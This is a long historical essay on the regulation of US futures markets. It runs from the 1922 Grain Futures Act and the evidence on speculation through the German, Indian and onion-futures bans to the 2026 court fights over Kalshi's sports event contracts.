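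The historian Jonathan Lurie thought that useful regulation had come mainly from the exchanges themselves, and that Tincher meant to make them govern themselves better under the threat of federal penalties. The 1922 Act supports him, because it made the exchange, rather than the Secretary, responsible for preventing manipulation. From 1910, the Board's own rules also let a committee respond to a corner by setting a fair settlement price, plus damages of up to 10 percent. In *Olsen* the Board claimed that there had been no corner for 15 years, and Taft accepted that corners had become less frequent since 1900.

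The economist Craig Pirrong is much less impressed. His 1995 study, which Saleuddin cites, counted 121 manipulations on the grain and meat exchanges of Chicago and other Midwestern cities, and another 28 in cotton between 1868 and 1921, and found that the exchanges had done little to stop them. Saleuddin adds that the Board rarely enforced its rule against corners, and that most traders regarded manipulation as normal. A Kansas City grain man told Griffin's lobbyists in 1921 that "your Exchange, if left to itself, cannot control manipulation of your futures". He belonged to a competing exchange, but the squeeze of May 1922 proved him right within a year. Members had little reason to be strict, because brokers earned commission on every trade, including those that a volatile market attracted, and the committee judging a manipulator might include people who had profited with him.

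If Pirrong is right, outsiders had to act, but for more than a decade they could do little. Saleuddin attributes this to capture. He argues that Congress gave the Board control over the entry of rivals, which is what an industry wants according to Stigler's theory, and that the Board gave up only information in exchange. He cites the letters, the weakened clauses and an episode from October 1921, when Morrill asked the Board about a man who had applied to work for the new enforcement agency. Griffin replied that the applicant was a former president of the exchange whom the Board had expelled for making fictitious trades, and then recommended him as "well qualified by experience and training".

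Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gates and Griffin were reporting on their own lobbying and had reason to credit themselves with the outcome. Wallace, President Coolidge and Capper already believed that markets should set farm prices, so the Board may have needed to do little persuading. The Board also failed to remove the cooperative clause and badly misjudged the reporting power. Saleuddin allows for this when he describes the 1922 Act as an engineered compromise in which the government got the information it wanted.

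The Board's influence showed more in the limits on the GFA's powers than in the conduct of its officials. Duvel and Brand plainly did not work for the exchange's benefit. They asked for powers it opposed, and Brand distrusted its leaders. But officials above them sometimes reprimanded GFA staff for interfering too much, and Congress refused to grant the powers Duvel and Brand wanted, so honest officials collected evidence they could not use.

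That evidence eventually worked against the exchange. According to Saleuddin, farmers' organizations and the GFA formed a coalition after 1933, used years of trading records to make their case, and got the 1936 Act through Congress. He attributes the farm lobby's part to revenge rather than hope of higher wheat prices, and the cooperative that had spent two years trying to get into the clearing house did have a grievance. He thinks the Act nevertheless benefited everyone. The benefit to customers is clear enough, since the Act protected their margin and punished brokers who cheated them. The exchange's later success does not show whether the Act reduced manipulation.

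Saleuddin may also overstate the importance of the Board's leaders, because he relies heavily on their own files, where farmers who wrote to Capper or millers who visited him would leave fewer traces. In a later book chapter, *The Legacy, Causes and Relevance of Interwar Futures Market Regulation* (Saleuddin 2018), he calls the system "polycentric", with many influences but always centred on the US government. This is a more modest claim than capture, and it better explains the 1936 Act, which the exchange did not want and could not stop.

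## The economic case for speculation and the evidence for it

The 1936 Act left small speculators free to trade partly because officials at the Grain Futures Administration (GFA) had come to think that hedgers needed them. Defenders of the exchanges had argued this since the 1890s, and had also claimed that speculators' trading produced prices the whole grain trade could use. Until 1923 hardly anyone had the figures to check either claim.

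### Risk transfer and price discovery

Suppose that after a harvest the country's grain elevators want to sell 80 million bushels of wheat futures to protect themselves against a fall in the price of their stored grain, and millers want to buy 20 million to fix the cost of their flour. Somebody else has to buy the other 60 million, or the elevators must cut their price until somebody does. Speculators buy because they hope to sell later at a profit. This risk transfer argument justifies the Chicago dentist's trade whatever the dentist's motives.

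The other argument is that speculation aids price discovery. When a trader reads early reports of frost in Russia and buys wheat futures, the price rises, and a Kansas farmer who sees the new price can turn down a dealer offering yesterday's. Economists usually added that speculation steadies prices, because speculators buy wheat after the harvest, when it is cheap, and sell it in spring, when it is scarce, which narrows the price gap between the seasons.

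That works only if speculators are right more often than wrong. People who buy because the price is already rising push it further from where it ought to be. A price can be public and widely used without being accurate, but the exchanges' defenders often treated people's use of Chicago prices as evidence that the prices were accurate.

### How the claims entered the statute

In May 1921 the House passed a bill that would have made exchanges limit speculative trading. The CFTC's account of these early laws quotes a warning from the time that legislation would cut speculation enough to "make hedging a most difficult thing". The Senate rejected the limits. According to a statement in the record of a later hearing, *To Prevent Sale of Cotton and Grain in Future Markets*, Congress refused to ban futures for a similar reason: a ban would deprive producers, merchants and manufacturers of their "insurance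 against price fluctuations".

Section 3 of the Grain Futures Act put a modest form of the argument into law in 1922. Its findings on hedging and pricing did not credit speculators with anything, and the section listed speculation alongside manipulation as a cause of sudden price swings. In 1936 Congress added that excessive speculation was a burden on interstate commerce. Neither law included Holmes's bolder claim that competent speculators even out prices.

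John Stassen, the Board's former lawyer, was scornful of how Congress had gone about it. In *Propaganda as Positive Law* (1982), he wrote that successive Congresses had added postscripts to the 1922 Act but "never edited the core text", which its drafters had hastily assembled from the remains of the 1921 Act. In his subtitle, he called Section 3 a case study of "How Economic Facts Can Be Changed by Act of Congress".

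He had a point about the method. The justices had told Congress in *Hill v. Wallace* what it would have to find, and Congress made that finding four months later. The squeeze of May 1922 was real evidence, but the drafters knew what they needed to find before they wrote the section. The *Commodity Exchange Act* of 1936 then replaced the word "grain" with "commodity" throughout the older law, which extended the finding from grains such as wheat to products such as butter and eggs.

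Once the finding was law, courts had little reason to re-examine it, and Taft accepted it in 1923. This deference protected both the part the industry liked, about the usefulness of futures, and the part it disliked, about sudden and unreasonable price swings. In 2000 Congress dropped the second part and rewrote the section to say that futures serve the public interest by providing a means of managing price risks and discovering prices.

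### What the experts knew before 1923

The economist Henry Crosby Emery, whose 1896 book on speculation was the standard academic defence of the exchanges, wrote that hedging was "now universal in the trade in grain", but he had no survey of hedgers to support this. When members of Congress pressed the grain trader Julius Barnes about speculators' losses, he referred them to a book by the economist James Boyle and offered a copy to any member who would promise to read it. Saleuddin found no data behind the theories in Boyle's book on speculation.

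Boyle was not a neutral expert. In a report the Board commissioned in 1920, he advised it to "court" academics so that their support would make the market more respectable. He had also investigated the grain trade for the government, and he may have believed everything he wrote. But at the time, the exchange's members held nearly all the information that could have proved him wrong, and they did not want to publish it.

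### An experiment that went against the exchanges

After the GFA began collecting reports on large accounts in 1923, the exchanges claimed that the reports frightened away wealthy buyers who would otherwise have held up the price of wheat. If this was true, large speculators should have come back as buyers once the reports stopped.

Secretary Jardine suspended the large-trader reports from late February 1927 until the end of October. The following year the Senate asked what had happened during the suspension. The Grain Futures Administration asked brokers for records of every account that had bought, sold or held more than 200,000 bushels between 3 January and 31 October, with code numbers in place of the traders' names. It could then compare the same large accounts before and during the suspension.

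The wealthy buyers did not come back. Large speculators were short before the suspension and held sizeable short positions throughout it, meaning they had sold more futures than they had bought and would gain if the price fell. The price fell in Chicago while it rose in foreign markets. The exchanges' own prediction had failed, although one season in one market is limited evidence and cannot show that the reports had no effect on anyone.

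The exchanges persuaded the next Secretary, Arthur Hyde, to repeat the experiment in October 1932. Prices fell again. This is weaker evidence than the first result, because wheat was falling for many other reasons in the worst winter of the Depression. But the total number of open contracts also fell, which is hard to reconcile with an influx of buyers. The exchanges did not win another suspension.

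### Who carried the hedgers' risk

More importantly, the GFA's records showed that small speculators were taking over the risk that hedgers wanted to shed, much as the exchanges had always claimed. GFA economists sorted accounts by size and followed them through the crop year. During the harvest season, when elevators and dealers were selling futures to hedge, holders of accounts between 1,000 and 100,000 bushels tended to be long, meaning that they had bought futures.

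Much of the rest was awkward for the industry. Many country elevators did not hedge at all, and some bought futures while already holding grain, which doubled their exposure to a fall in price. (Traders called this a "Texas hedge".) Large speculators, the people Holmes had presumably meant by competent men, were more often short at harvest, so they were selling alongside the hedgers. One trader changed position too quickly to look like a patient carrier of other people's risk, going from owning 7.3 million bushels of futures in late December 1925 to being short 9.9 million less than two weeks later, and was long again by 3 February.

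The small speculators also lost money as a group. John Maynard Keynes had argued in 1923 that hedgers pay speculators for bearing risk, by selling futures for slightly less than the price they expect later. If so, a speculator who bought futures at every harvest should have made money in the long run. Wheat fell for much of the period the GFA studied, so buyers would have lost in those years even if Keynes was right. But the finding means that the public was insuring hedgers and, for a time at least, losing money by doing so.

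The exchanges knew how much they depended on these customers. At a private conference in 1933, F. B. Wells, a lobbyist from Minneapolis, described people who traded between 5,000 and 20,000 bushels as "our mainstay". Emery and Boyle both thought that unfit speculators should stay out of the market, and as late as 1926 the Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep out "incompetent speculators". The GFA's evidence suggests that a market that followed this advice would have had trouble filling hedgers' orders at harvest.

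### Working's tests

Holbrook Working, of Stanford's Food Research Institute, used government data and the exchanges' prices. He praised the GFA for building up its research before it tried to manage the market. His work is the best evidence for the price discovery claim, and he designed it so that the results could have contradicted that claim.

A 1933 study compared the July and September wheat contracts in Chicago for each year from 1885. July wheat came mostly from the old harvest and September wheat from the new one. If futures prices reflect real conditions, the gap between the two should depend on how much old wheat is left. When plenty is left, the September price should exceed the July price by roughly the cost of storage, because otherwise nobody would store wheat. When old wheat is scarce, the July price should rise above the September price, which gives anyone who still has old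 wheat a reason to sell it now.

Working found that the price gap between the two contracts closely followed the size of the stocks, and economists still call the relationship the Working curve. Gamblers setting the two prices at random would not have produced such a curve. The result does not show that the general level of prices was right, since both contracts could have been 20 cents too high while the gap between them was correct. A corner in July wheat would also push the July price above the September price, although someone who knew the size of the stocks might notice that the gap was too large.

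In 1960 he proposed a way to measure whether a market had more speculation than its hedgers needed. When hedgers are selling more than they are buying, his index is

T = 1 + SS / (HL + HS)

where SS is the amount speculators have sold, and HL and HS are the amounts hedgers have bought and sold. (If hedgers are buying more than they are selling, the amount speculators have bought replaces SS.) In the earlier example, hedgers have sold 80 million bushels and bought 20 million, so speculators have to be long 60 million on balance. If they have bought 70 million and sold 10 million, T is 1 + 10/100, or 1.10. The extra tenth comes from speculators dealing with each other. Working thought a market needed some of this surplus, because buyers and sellers rarely arrive at the same moment. He also found that speculation generally grew where hedging grew, which is what one would expect if it was serving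 hedgers.

The index can make a market look less speculative than it is. Working noticed that many merchants hedged only when they expected the price to move against them, and he called some of this "speculative hedging", but the index counts all of it as hedging.

Working and the GFA disagreed about what the evidence meant for regulation. George Wright Hoffman, a consultant to the GFA, had found that large speculators were long when prices rose and short when they fell, and concluded in 1937 that their trading moved the price. Working objected to his use of correlations, because good news about the price of wheat would lead large traders to buy and also raise the price, even if their buying had no effect. *Clashing Analyses of Speculation and the Early Regulation of US Futures Markets* (Berdell and Choi, 2018) reports that Working also rejected the tighter trading rules that the GFA wanted.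 He tried to persuade the Secretary of Agriculture to use discretion instead, guided by the gaps between neighbouring futures prices. Working's criticism of the correlations was sound, but it left open whether a trader who could sell 17 million bushels in a fortnight affected the price.

### Milton Friedman's paper on currencies

Exchanges began to commission economists more openly in the 1970s. In 1971 Leo Melamed, chairman of the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, wanted to offer futures in foreign currencies. Governments had fixed the exchange rates between the main currencies since the Second World War, but that system was breaking down. Melamed paid Milton Friedman several thousand dollars to write a short paper, *The Need for Futures Markets in Currencies*, which Friedman finished that December. The exchange opened its currency market in May 1972.

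Friedman reused the risk transfer argument almost unchanged. Companies that traded abroad would face larger swings in exchange rates and would want to hedge. Their purchases and sales would not match at every moment, so the market would need speculators to take the other side, and more speculators would make hedging easier. He also thought the United States would gain from having the market at home.

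The Mercantile Exchange paid Friedman for the use of his name, but it already knew his views when it chose him, and he had been making much of this argument for nearly twenty years. In a 1953 essay he called for floating exchange rates and defended currency speculators. He argued that speculation can destabilize a price only if speculators, on average, buy high and sell low, and that people who do that lose money and eventually leave the market.

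The 1953 argument had a weakness that the GFA's records could have revealed. Small grain speculators did lose money as a group, but new customers kept replacing the ones who gave up. The economist William Baumol also showed in 1957 that speculators could in theory profit while making price swings worse.

Friedman correctly forecast that companies would want to hedge. Governments gave up fixed exchange rates in 1973, and currency futures flourished. But most companies kept hedging through private forward contracts with their banks. That market remained much larger than the one in Chicago, so the need for an exchange was less clear than the need for hedging.

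### Options and the formula

Options had a worse reputation than futures. The 1936 Act banned them on the regulated commodities, and the industry's own witnesses had not helped the case for them. At the 1933 conferences, a grain company executive said that short-term options had legitimate uses. Duvel, by then head of the GFA, answered that people in the grain business hardly used them, and an official of the Chicago clearing house added that professionals usually sold them to small speculators.

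In the late 1960s the Chicago Board of Trade proposed an exchange for options on company shares. The exchange needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Congress had created in 1934, when many people blamed speculation in shares and options for the crash of 1929. *Creation of a Market Network* (Millo, 2004) describes the SEC's first reaction as "immensely hostile". The Board hired consultants, who recruited academic economists and produced a favourable report in 1969. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened in April 1973.

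A few weeks later Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for the price of an option. As a simplified example, suppose a share costs $100 today and will be worth either $120 or $90 in a month. An option to buy the share for $100 at that time will be worth either $20 or nothing. Ignoring interest, someone could get the same payoff by borrowing $60 and buying two-thirds of a share.

| | Today | Share rises to $120 | Share falls to $90 |
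|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of a share | costs $66.67 | worth $80 | worth $60 |
| Loan | brings in $60 | repay $60 | repay $60 |
| Net | costs $6.67 | $20 | $0 |

The option must therefore cost $6.67, or traders could make a riskless profit by buying whichever was cheaper and selling the other. Surprisingly, this price does not depend on how likely the share is to rise. A bookmaker has to estimate the odds, but a dealer who sells this option can cover the risk exactly by holding two-thirds of a share. Black and Scholes did the same calculation for a share whose price moves continuously, so the dealer has to keep adjusting the holding.

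For *Constructing a Market, Performing Theory* (2003), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo interviewed people who had worked in the new market. The exchange's lawyer, Burton Rissman, told them that the formula had ended the issue of gambling by leading people to see options trading as efficient pricing.

That is good evidence about what happened after the exchange opened, but the formula can hardly explain the SEC's approval of the exchange, which came before the formula was published. Millo's 2004 paper gives a more convincing reason. The SEC had spent the 1960s building up its expertise and was fighting the New York Stock Exchange over fixed commissions. It came to see the proposal as an asset rather than a threat, because supervising a new kind of market gave it another way to increase its influence.

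MacKenzie and Millo also found that the market was not an independent test of the formula, because traders' use of it affected prices. Option prices matched the formula poorly at first but came to match it closely over several years, reaching a good fit in the late 1970s. This was partly because traders had begun to use the formula, some of them carrying printed sheets of its prices onto the trading floor. The fit worsened after the stock market crash of 1987, when traders began to charge much more for protection against large falls. The formula was well reasoned and very useful to dealers, but it did not answer the complaint from 1933, because correctly priced options can still go mostly to small speculators who lose money.

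The economic argument also let exchanges abandon their older argument that contracts settled only in cash were gambling. *From Green Fields to Green Felt Tables and Back* (Millo, 2007) recounts how the Board had used that argument against bucket shops. By the 1950s, according to most estimates, only 3 to 5 percent of futures ended in delivery. In the early 1980s regulators approved futures on stock indexes, which pay the change in an average of share prices and involve no delivery. Under the rule in *Irwin v. Williar* such a contract would have been a wager, but it could be a good hedge for a pension fund.

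### When to believe an interested party

Much of this history supports a cynical reading. The exchanges earned commission on every trade, so they benefited from the argument that more speculation is better. They made their strongest claims about hedging when nobody else could check them, and they resisted the reports that made checking possible. They used almost anything as proof. When the government's Federal Farm Board bought wheat futures in 1930 in a failed attempt to hold up prices, an amused lobbyist for the exchanges wrote to the Board's president that people in the futures markets were now saying the government had "proved the need for Futures Trading". Industry funding of research has also continued. Berdell and Choi, who studied Working's quarrel with the GFA, disclose support from a foundation affiliated with the CME, which now owns the Board of Trade.

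Yet the GFA, which had good reason to find fault with the exchanges, confirmed their central claim that speculators carried the hedgers' risk. "We believe in the futures market," Duvel told Congress in 1934, while asking for more power over it. The GFA had an interest in defending futures, since it would have had nothing to supervise if Congress had banned them. But its officials could have won popularity by blaming speculators for everything, and they didn't. When Senator Capper passed on a rumour in 1929 that speculators were selling wheat to embarrass the President, Duvel checked the reports and told Capper it was unfounded.

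Later evidence also tends to favor the claim that futures markets steady prices, which had the least support when Holmes relied on it. Jacks compared prices before and after futures markets opened or closed, and generally found smaller swings when a market was open. The Cato Institute's *No Theory No Evidence No Problem* examines whether speculators caused the boom in commodity prices before the financial crisis of 2008. If they had pushed prices too high, consumers would have bought less and unsold stocks should have piled up. The article looks for such distortions across many commodities and concludes that ordinary supply and demand explain the boom better, although it concedes that the findings are not decisive. Cato generally opposes regulation, so its conclusion is no surprise, but anyone can check the figures on stocks. Other economists have found signs that large speculative positions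 do move prices, and the results depend a good deal on how a researcher sets up the statistics.

The source of the money was a poor guide to which claims were true. The exchange paid Boyle and the Mercantile Exchange paid Friedman, and their main point about hedging has held up. The same industry claimed that large buyers would return once the reports stopped, and that was wrong. It mattered more whether anyone outside the industry could get the data, and whether the claim was specific enough to be disproved. The prediction about large buyers was disproved in eight months, but no season's prices could disprove a claim as general as "speculation benefits commerce."

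Working showed that the price gap between July and September wheat futures followed wheat stocks, and the GFA showed that small speculators made hedging possible. Both findings were well tested, but they would not have satisfied someone who thought it wrong for a market to depend on the losses of ice dealers and clothing merchants, because they answered a different objection.

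## Where futures were banned, and why the gambling question returned

Economic evidence did not always prevent bans on futures. In 1892 and 1893 a German commission questioned more than a hundred witnesses and advised against banning futures in any commodity, but in 1896 the German parliament banned grain futures. The U.S. Congress banned onion futures in 1958 but still allowed wheat futures. Despite the American exchanges' earlier legal victory, by 2026 courts were again deciding whether a state could treat contracts on a federally approved exchange as gambling.

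### Germany's ban on grain futures

Germany was the first country to ban futures in particular commodities. *Sound Speculators* (Lubinski and Rischbieter, 2021) compares the German debate with the one in British India. German opposition to futures hardened in September 1888, when members of Hamburg's new futures exchange bought up all the available stock of one class of goods to drive up its price. In 1892 the chancellor appointed an Exchange Enquiry Commission, which met 93 times and heard 115 witnesses.

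The public and the parliament mostly asked whether futures trading was gambling. The commission spent much less time on that question, partly because its members and witnesses, like American judges, could not find a workable test of whether traders had meant to deliver.

The traders admitted that 1888 had been a disgrace, but one of them called it a "childhood illness" of the trade. They presented themselves as sound speculators and said their closed membership protected the public. A newcomer to the Hamburg coffee exchange needed two members to vouch for him and then had to pass a secret ballot. Wholesalers elsewhere in Germany saw this closed membership as the problem. Their harshest spokesman, a merchant named van Gülpen, accepted that futures trading was justified but objected that only insiders could see what was going on.

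The commission proposed a register of futures traders and a state board to oversee the exchanges. The government's first draft, in December 1894, largely followed this advice. Merchants who dealt in physical grain in Prussia objected strongly, and the parliament added a ban on futures in grain and mill products. The Exchange Act took effect on 1 January 1897 and left futures in coffee, sugar and cotton legal.

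Berlin's grain traders then left the official exchange, met elsewhere, wrote new contract terms and kept making forward trades. The drafters had worded the ban so naively that these trades did not technically break it. In 1908 a new law explicitly allowed standardized forward trades in grain, which had all the features of futures. Lubinski and Rischbieter report that more recent studies find the 1896 Act had little effect, although older histories claim it drove business abroad.

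Expert opinion favored the German exchanges, as it did the American ones, but they lacked support in the grain trade. In Washington, elevator owners and millers had testified that they needed futures to hedge, whereas in Berlin the merchants who handled real grain were among those asking for the ban. Coffee futures probably escaped the ban because Germany grew no coffee, so no German farmer could blame the Hamburg exchange for the price of his crop. The German exchanges also had no equivalent of the GFA, whose officials defended futures to Congress in the 1930s using their own records.

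### Calcutta's line between trade and betting

Futures markets in British India survived without any law to protect them. The Marwari, a trading community bound by kinship, caste and religion, owned many of those in Calcutta. Marwari migrants had also brought the city a popular form of betting on rain. Betting-house owners offered odds against rain, and customers who bet on it won if enough fell within a set time to overflow a small raised tank.

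Kristodas Pal, a newspaper editor, argued that if the government stopped rain gambling, it should also suppress forward dealing in jute, opium and gold shares. The Bengal council banned rain gambling in 1897 but did not restrict futures trading. In 1911 the Indian Jute Mills Association, which represented mostly British-run mills, asked the Bengal government to ban jute futures because they kept the price of raw jute too high, but the government did not do so.

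A year later, shops taking bets on cotton price figures were spreading through Calcutta, and the police believed the owners were cheating. Marwari leaders publicly demanded that the shops be closed. Like the Chicago Board of Trade in its campaign against bucket shops, they were showing the authorities that their own trading was not gambling. In 1926 Debi Prosad Khaitan, a Marwari member of the Bengal council, introduced a bill that would have set standard rules for exchanges and declared any exchange that broke them a common gambling house. The bill lapsed, a similar one failed the next year, and the Marwari exchanges kept operating. Their members could rely on the community's own credit network and ways of settling disputes, so they needed courts less than a Chicago broker with customers in Missouri did.

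Lubinski and Rischbieter conclude that people in Germany and India argued at least as much about who could profit from futures as about whether anyone meant to deliver. The article relies on Hamburg's coffee wholesalers and, for India, on English-language sources, so it provides less information about the Prussian grain merchants who obtained a ban. But the conclusion fits the American farmers who resented Chicago's power over their crop.

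### Onions

In the 1950s the Chicago Mercantile Exchange was a smaller exchange than the Board of Trade, and onions accounted for about a fifth of its trading. In late 1955 two traders, Sam Siegel and Vincent Kosuga, bought some 30 million pounds of onions, nearly all there were in Chicago. They then sold large numbers of onion futures and flooded the market with their onions. The price of a 50-pound bag fell from $2.75 in August 1955 to 10 cents the following March, less than the empty bag cost.

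Onion growers wanted the futures market closed, and Representative Gerald Ford of Michigan, the future president, sponsored a bill to close it. Everett Harris, who ran the exchange, compared the bill to burning down a barn to find a suspected rat. President Eisenhower signed the Onion Futures Act in August 1958, and a federal court in Chicago rejected the exchange's challenge the next year.

Onion futures had most of what had made wheat futures respectable, including an organized exchange and a clearing house. Federal supervision was newer, since Congress had added onions to the Commodity Exchange Act only in 1955, the year of the corner. Their weakest point was commercial support. Onions spoil, so dealers can store a crop only from autumn to spring, and the trade had no equivalent of the elevator companies and millers who hedged wheat all year and could explain to congressmen why they needed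 to.

The ban gave economists an unusual chance to compare onion prices with and without a futures market. Holbrook Working, whose studies of wheat prices had supported the exchanges, found in 1960 that onion prices had swung less between harvest and spring in the years when dealers hedged heavily. His colleague Roger Gray reported in 1963 that the wider swings had returned after the ban. Aaron Johnson of the Department of Agriculture published a study in 1973 of prices from 1930 to 1968, and found no significant difference he could attribute to futures trading.

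Johnson's longer record deserves more weight because onion harvests vary so much with the weather that a few seasons prove little. None of the three studies supports the growers' belief that futures had generally made prices less stable. But the studies don't address the growers' best complaint, that two men had deliberately caused one ruinous season.

Onions are still excluded from the federal definition of a commodity, and the only other exclusion is box-office receipts. In June 2010 the CFTC approved contracts on films' opening-weekend takings over the studios' objections. Within weeks Congress excluded box-office receipts from the definition, so the contracts never traded. The market was supposed to take on risks for the studios, the onion growers and the Prussian grain merchants. These are only three cases, but legislators seem to find it much easier to ban a market when its supposed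 beneficiaries ask them to.

### Federal authority and the end of delivery

In the Carrollton case of 1933, even the dissenting justices thought that a state could treat a customer's trades on an approved exchange as gambling. Congress removed that power in 1974, when it created the CFTC and gave it "exclusive jurisdiction" over futures trading on approved exchanges. The CFTC's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposal for new rules, recounts one senator's warning that letting the states regulate too could lead to "total chaos", and another's explanation that the drafters had struck out limiting language "to assure that Federal preemption is complete".

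In return, an exchange had to show that each new contract was not contrary to the public interest. The CFTC took this to mean that the contract needed an economic purpose, such as hedging or price discovery. Instead of a judge deciding what two traders had intended, as under the old rule, a federal agency now reviewed the contract's purpose once, before trading began.

That change made cash settlement possible. In 1981 the CFTC approved a futures contract on the interest rate for Eurodollars (dollar deposits in banks outside the United States), and in 1982 it approved one on a stock index. Suppose a pension fund sells an index contract worth $500 a point when the index stands at 120, and the index has fallen to 110 when the contract ends. The fund receives $5,000, which offsets part of the fall in the value of its shares. The contract is settled entirely in cash, and neither side ever had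 the right to demand shares.

Holmes's argument in *Christie* doesn't cover a cash-settled index contract, because there is no delivery for set-off to replace. The defence of cash settlement is that the contract doesn't need delivery to keep its price in line with the index. The last payment is calculated from the index, so the contract's price has to match the index at final settlement.

Under the economic purpose test the CFTC approved contracts on consumer prices, catastrophe insurance, barge freight rates and the temperature in Atlanta. It now points out that nobody ever used the test to prohibit a contract, and regards this as a sign that the test was of little use. Perhaps, instead, exchanges didn't propose contracts that would have failed. Congress repealed the test in 2000. Since then an exchange has been able to certify for itself that a contract complies with the law and list it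 the next business day.

### Contracts on events

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the home team wins on Sunday. One customer buys the "yes" side for 62 cents and another buys the "no" side for 38 cents. Together they put up the dollar, and whoever is right collects it. The exchange earns a fee either way, and the "yes" price can serve as an estimate that the home team has a 62 percent chance of winning.

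A bookmaker sets the odds and takes the other side of the bet. On an evenly matched game he typically asks a customer to stake $110 to win $100, so the customer loses an average of $5. The CFTC relies on this difference between bookmakers and exchanges to distinguish event contracts from sports gambling, and much the same difference separated the Chicago pit from a bucket shop. It is not always clear, though, and the law professor Vladeck (2026) notes in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that Kalshi, the exchange at the centre of the dispute, sometimes participates in the trades it hosts.

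The CFTC approved HedgeStreet, its first exchange for such contracts, in 2004. In 2008, still unsure what the contracts were for, it described them as a way of pooling information and asked the public what interest they served if traders didn't use them to manage commercial risk. It received 31 comments and took no further action.

In 2010, as part of its response to the financial crisis, Congress let the CFTC ban event contracts involving war, terrorism, assassination, illegal activity or "gaming" if it found them contrary to the public interest. Senator Blanche Lincoln, who wrote the provision, told the Senate that contracts on the Super Bowl or the Kentucky Derby "would be used solely for gambling." In a 2026 letter to the CFTC, written from her own policy firm, she cited the Super Bowl as an event with "strong commercial value".

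For more than a decade the CFTC took a view similar to the senator's earlier one. In 2012 it prohibited contracts on congressional and presidential elections. In December 2020 an exchange called ErisX proposed contracts on professional football games, open only to businesses with a commercial stake in the games, such as licensed bookmakers and stadium vendors. ErisX withdrew the plan the day before the CFTC's deadline for a decision, and a commissioner later said the staff had already drafted an order prohibiting it.

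Kalshi proposed contracts on which party would control each house of Congress. The CFTC prohibited them in September 2023, reasoning that gaming meant gambling, which included staking money on the outcome of a contest. Kalshi sued. In September 2024 Judge Jia Cobb, of the federal district court in Washington, ruled that the contracts involved neither gaming nor unlawful activity, so the agency had no power to prohibit them on that ground. She did not decide whether they were good for the public. The CFTC dropped its appeal in May 2025.

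By then Kalshi was offering contracts on sports. Four years after ErisX failed to open a football market limited to hedgers, Kalshi opened one for everybody by certifying its own contracts. Trading on federally registered prediction markets, as these exchanges are known, passed $25 billion in 2025.

### Who decides

State gambling regulators told Kalshi to stop, and Kalshi asked federal courts to block them. The cases depend on whether federal law preempts state law. A federal statute can displace state law expressly, or by implication if Congress has taken over a whole field or the state law would obstruct the federal one.

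In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. It wrote that Congress had meant to "do away with the patchwork of state regulations". On 25 September the Sixth Circuit ruled against Kalshi in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026), after trial judges had ruled for the state in Ohio and for Kalshi in Tennessee. The appeals court held that Kalshi had not shown that its sports contracts were swaps, the kind of contract over which it said the CFTC had exclusive jurisdiction. It also held that even if they were swaps, federal law did not displace the two states' gambling laws. Either holding alone would have defeated Kalshi.

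By 9 November, according to Vladeck, the appeals courts had split two to one, and the U.S. Supreme Court had three petitions before it. In late October the CFTC sued Utah to keep it from enforcing its gambling laws against Kalshi, and the next day Utah prosecutors charged the company and its two founders with felonies.

#### The exchanges' case

Kalshi and the CFTC start with the statutory definition of a swap, which since 2010 has included a contract whose payment depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence." A championship game fills hotels and sells advertising, so it seems to qualify. Congress gave the CFTC exclusive jurisdiction over swaps on approved exchanges, so if sports contracts are swaps, Ohio cannot ban them there, just as it cannot ban wheat futures traded in Chicago.

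The CFTC adds that Congress excludes things by name when it wants to, as it did with onions and films. Congress knew in 2010 that someone might offer contracts on the Super Bowl, but wrote only that the CFTC "may" prohibit them after considering the public interest. If every state could apply its own gambling law, exchanges would also face fifty sets of rules for contracts on weather and crop yields, which have traded for years without much controversy.

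The CFTC also makes the old economic argument that event contracts let people hedge risks no other instrument covers, and that their prices are useful forecasts. It cites a paper published by the Federal Reserve on Kalshi's markets in economic statistics. The paper is decent evidence for those markets, but it does not show that anyone who isn't betting needs a price for a sports game.

#### The states' case

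The states can answer that the exchanges' reading of "swap" covers too much. If a contract on a football result is a swap because the result has commercial consequences, so is a bet with a licensed bookmaker in Ohio. Members of the public may trade swaps only on a federally approved exchange, so every state-licensed sportsbook would be breaking federal law. Congress is unlikely to have intended that in a statute about the financial crisis, passed when another federal law still stopped most states from legalizing sports betting. After the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that other law in 2018, many states legalized sports betting, with licences, taxes and age limits that Kalshi's contracts bypass.

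States have regulated gambling throughout American history, and courts usually expect Congress to be clear when it takes over such a subject. Congress was clear in 2000, when it expressly displaced state laws on gaming and bucket shops for certain trades made off the regulated exchanges. In 2010 it did not repeat that language for swaps traded on the exchanges.

Federal review is also limited. An exchange can list a contract a day after certifying it. The CFTC concedes that while it considers whether a contract is contrary to the public interest, it can only request a suspension, so the public may trade the contract for months before the agency prohibits it. The agency also now calls its own 2012 reasoning incorrect.

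Both sides have practical interests as well as principles at stake. States collect taxes from licensed bookmakers, and the CFTC would gain a large new market to supervise. The weak point in the exchanges' legal case is that they need a definition of "swap" that includes their contracts but excludes a bet with a bookmaker. The states have to explain how the CFTC's "exclusive" jurisdiction leaves room for their own regulation. They also have to explain why a contract on rainfall is a financial instrument but one on football is a bet. The Bengal council faced a similar question in 1897.

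### Christie, 121 years later

The exchanges' best argument resembles Holmes's first one, that Illinois could not have chartered the Board of Trade and also regarded its pits as illegal. Kalshi says its approval from the CFTC settles the matter. But Illinois had written both the charter and the bucket-shop law, so Holmes could treat the conflict as a question of what one legislature meant. Kalshi's approval comes from the federal government and the gambling laws come from the states, so the exchanges now rely on federal preemption of state law, as the Board of Trade relied on its charter in 1905.

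Holmes's other arguments, about hedging and the public value of the prices, apply less well to football contracts. ErisX named plausible hedgers for football, but it would have let only businesses like those trade, while Kalshi lets anyone trade. A stadium caterer might use the odds on a playoff game, but bookmakers already publish odds.

The exchange's position has also reversed. In 1905 the Board was the established business, and the bucket shops relied on the prices it produced. ErisX's contracts would have tracked the point spreads that bookmakers already offered, and state-licensed bookmakers now complain that a competitor sells a similar product without a state licence. In most states, Kalshi cannot set itself apart from a disreputable rival as the Board did, because its nearest rival is legal.

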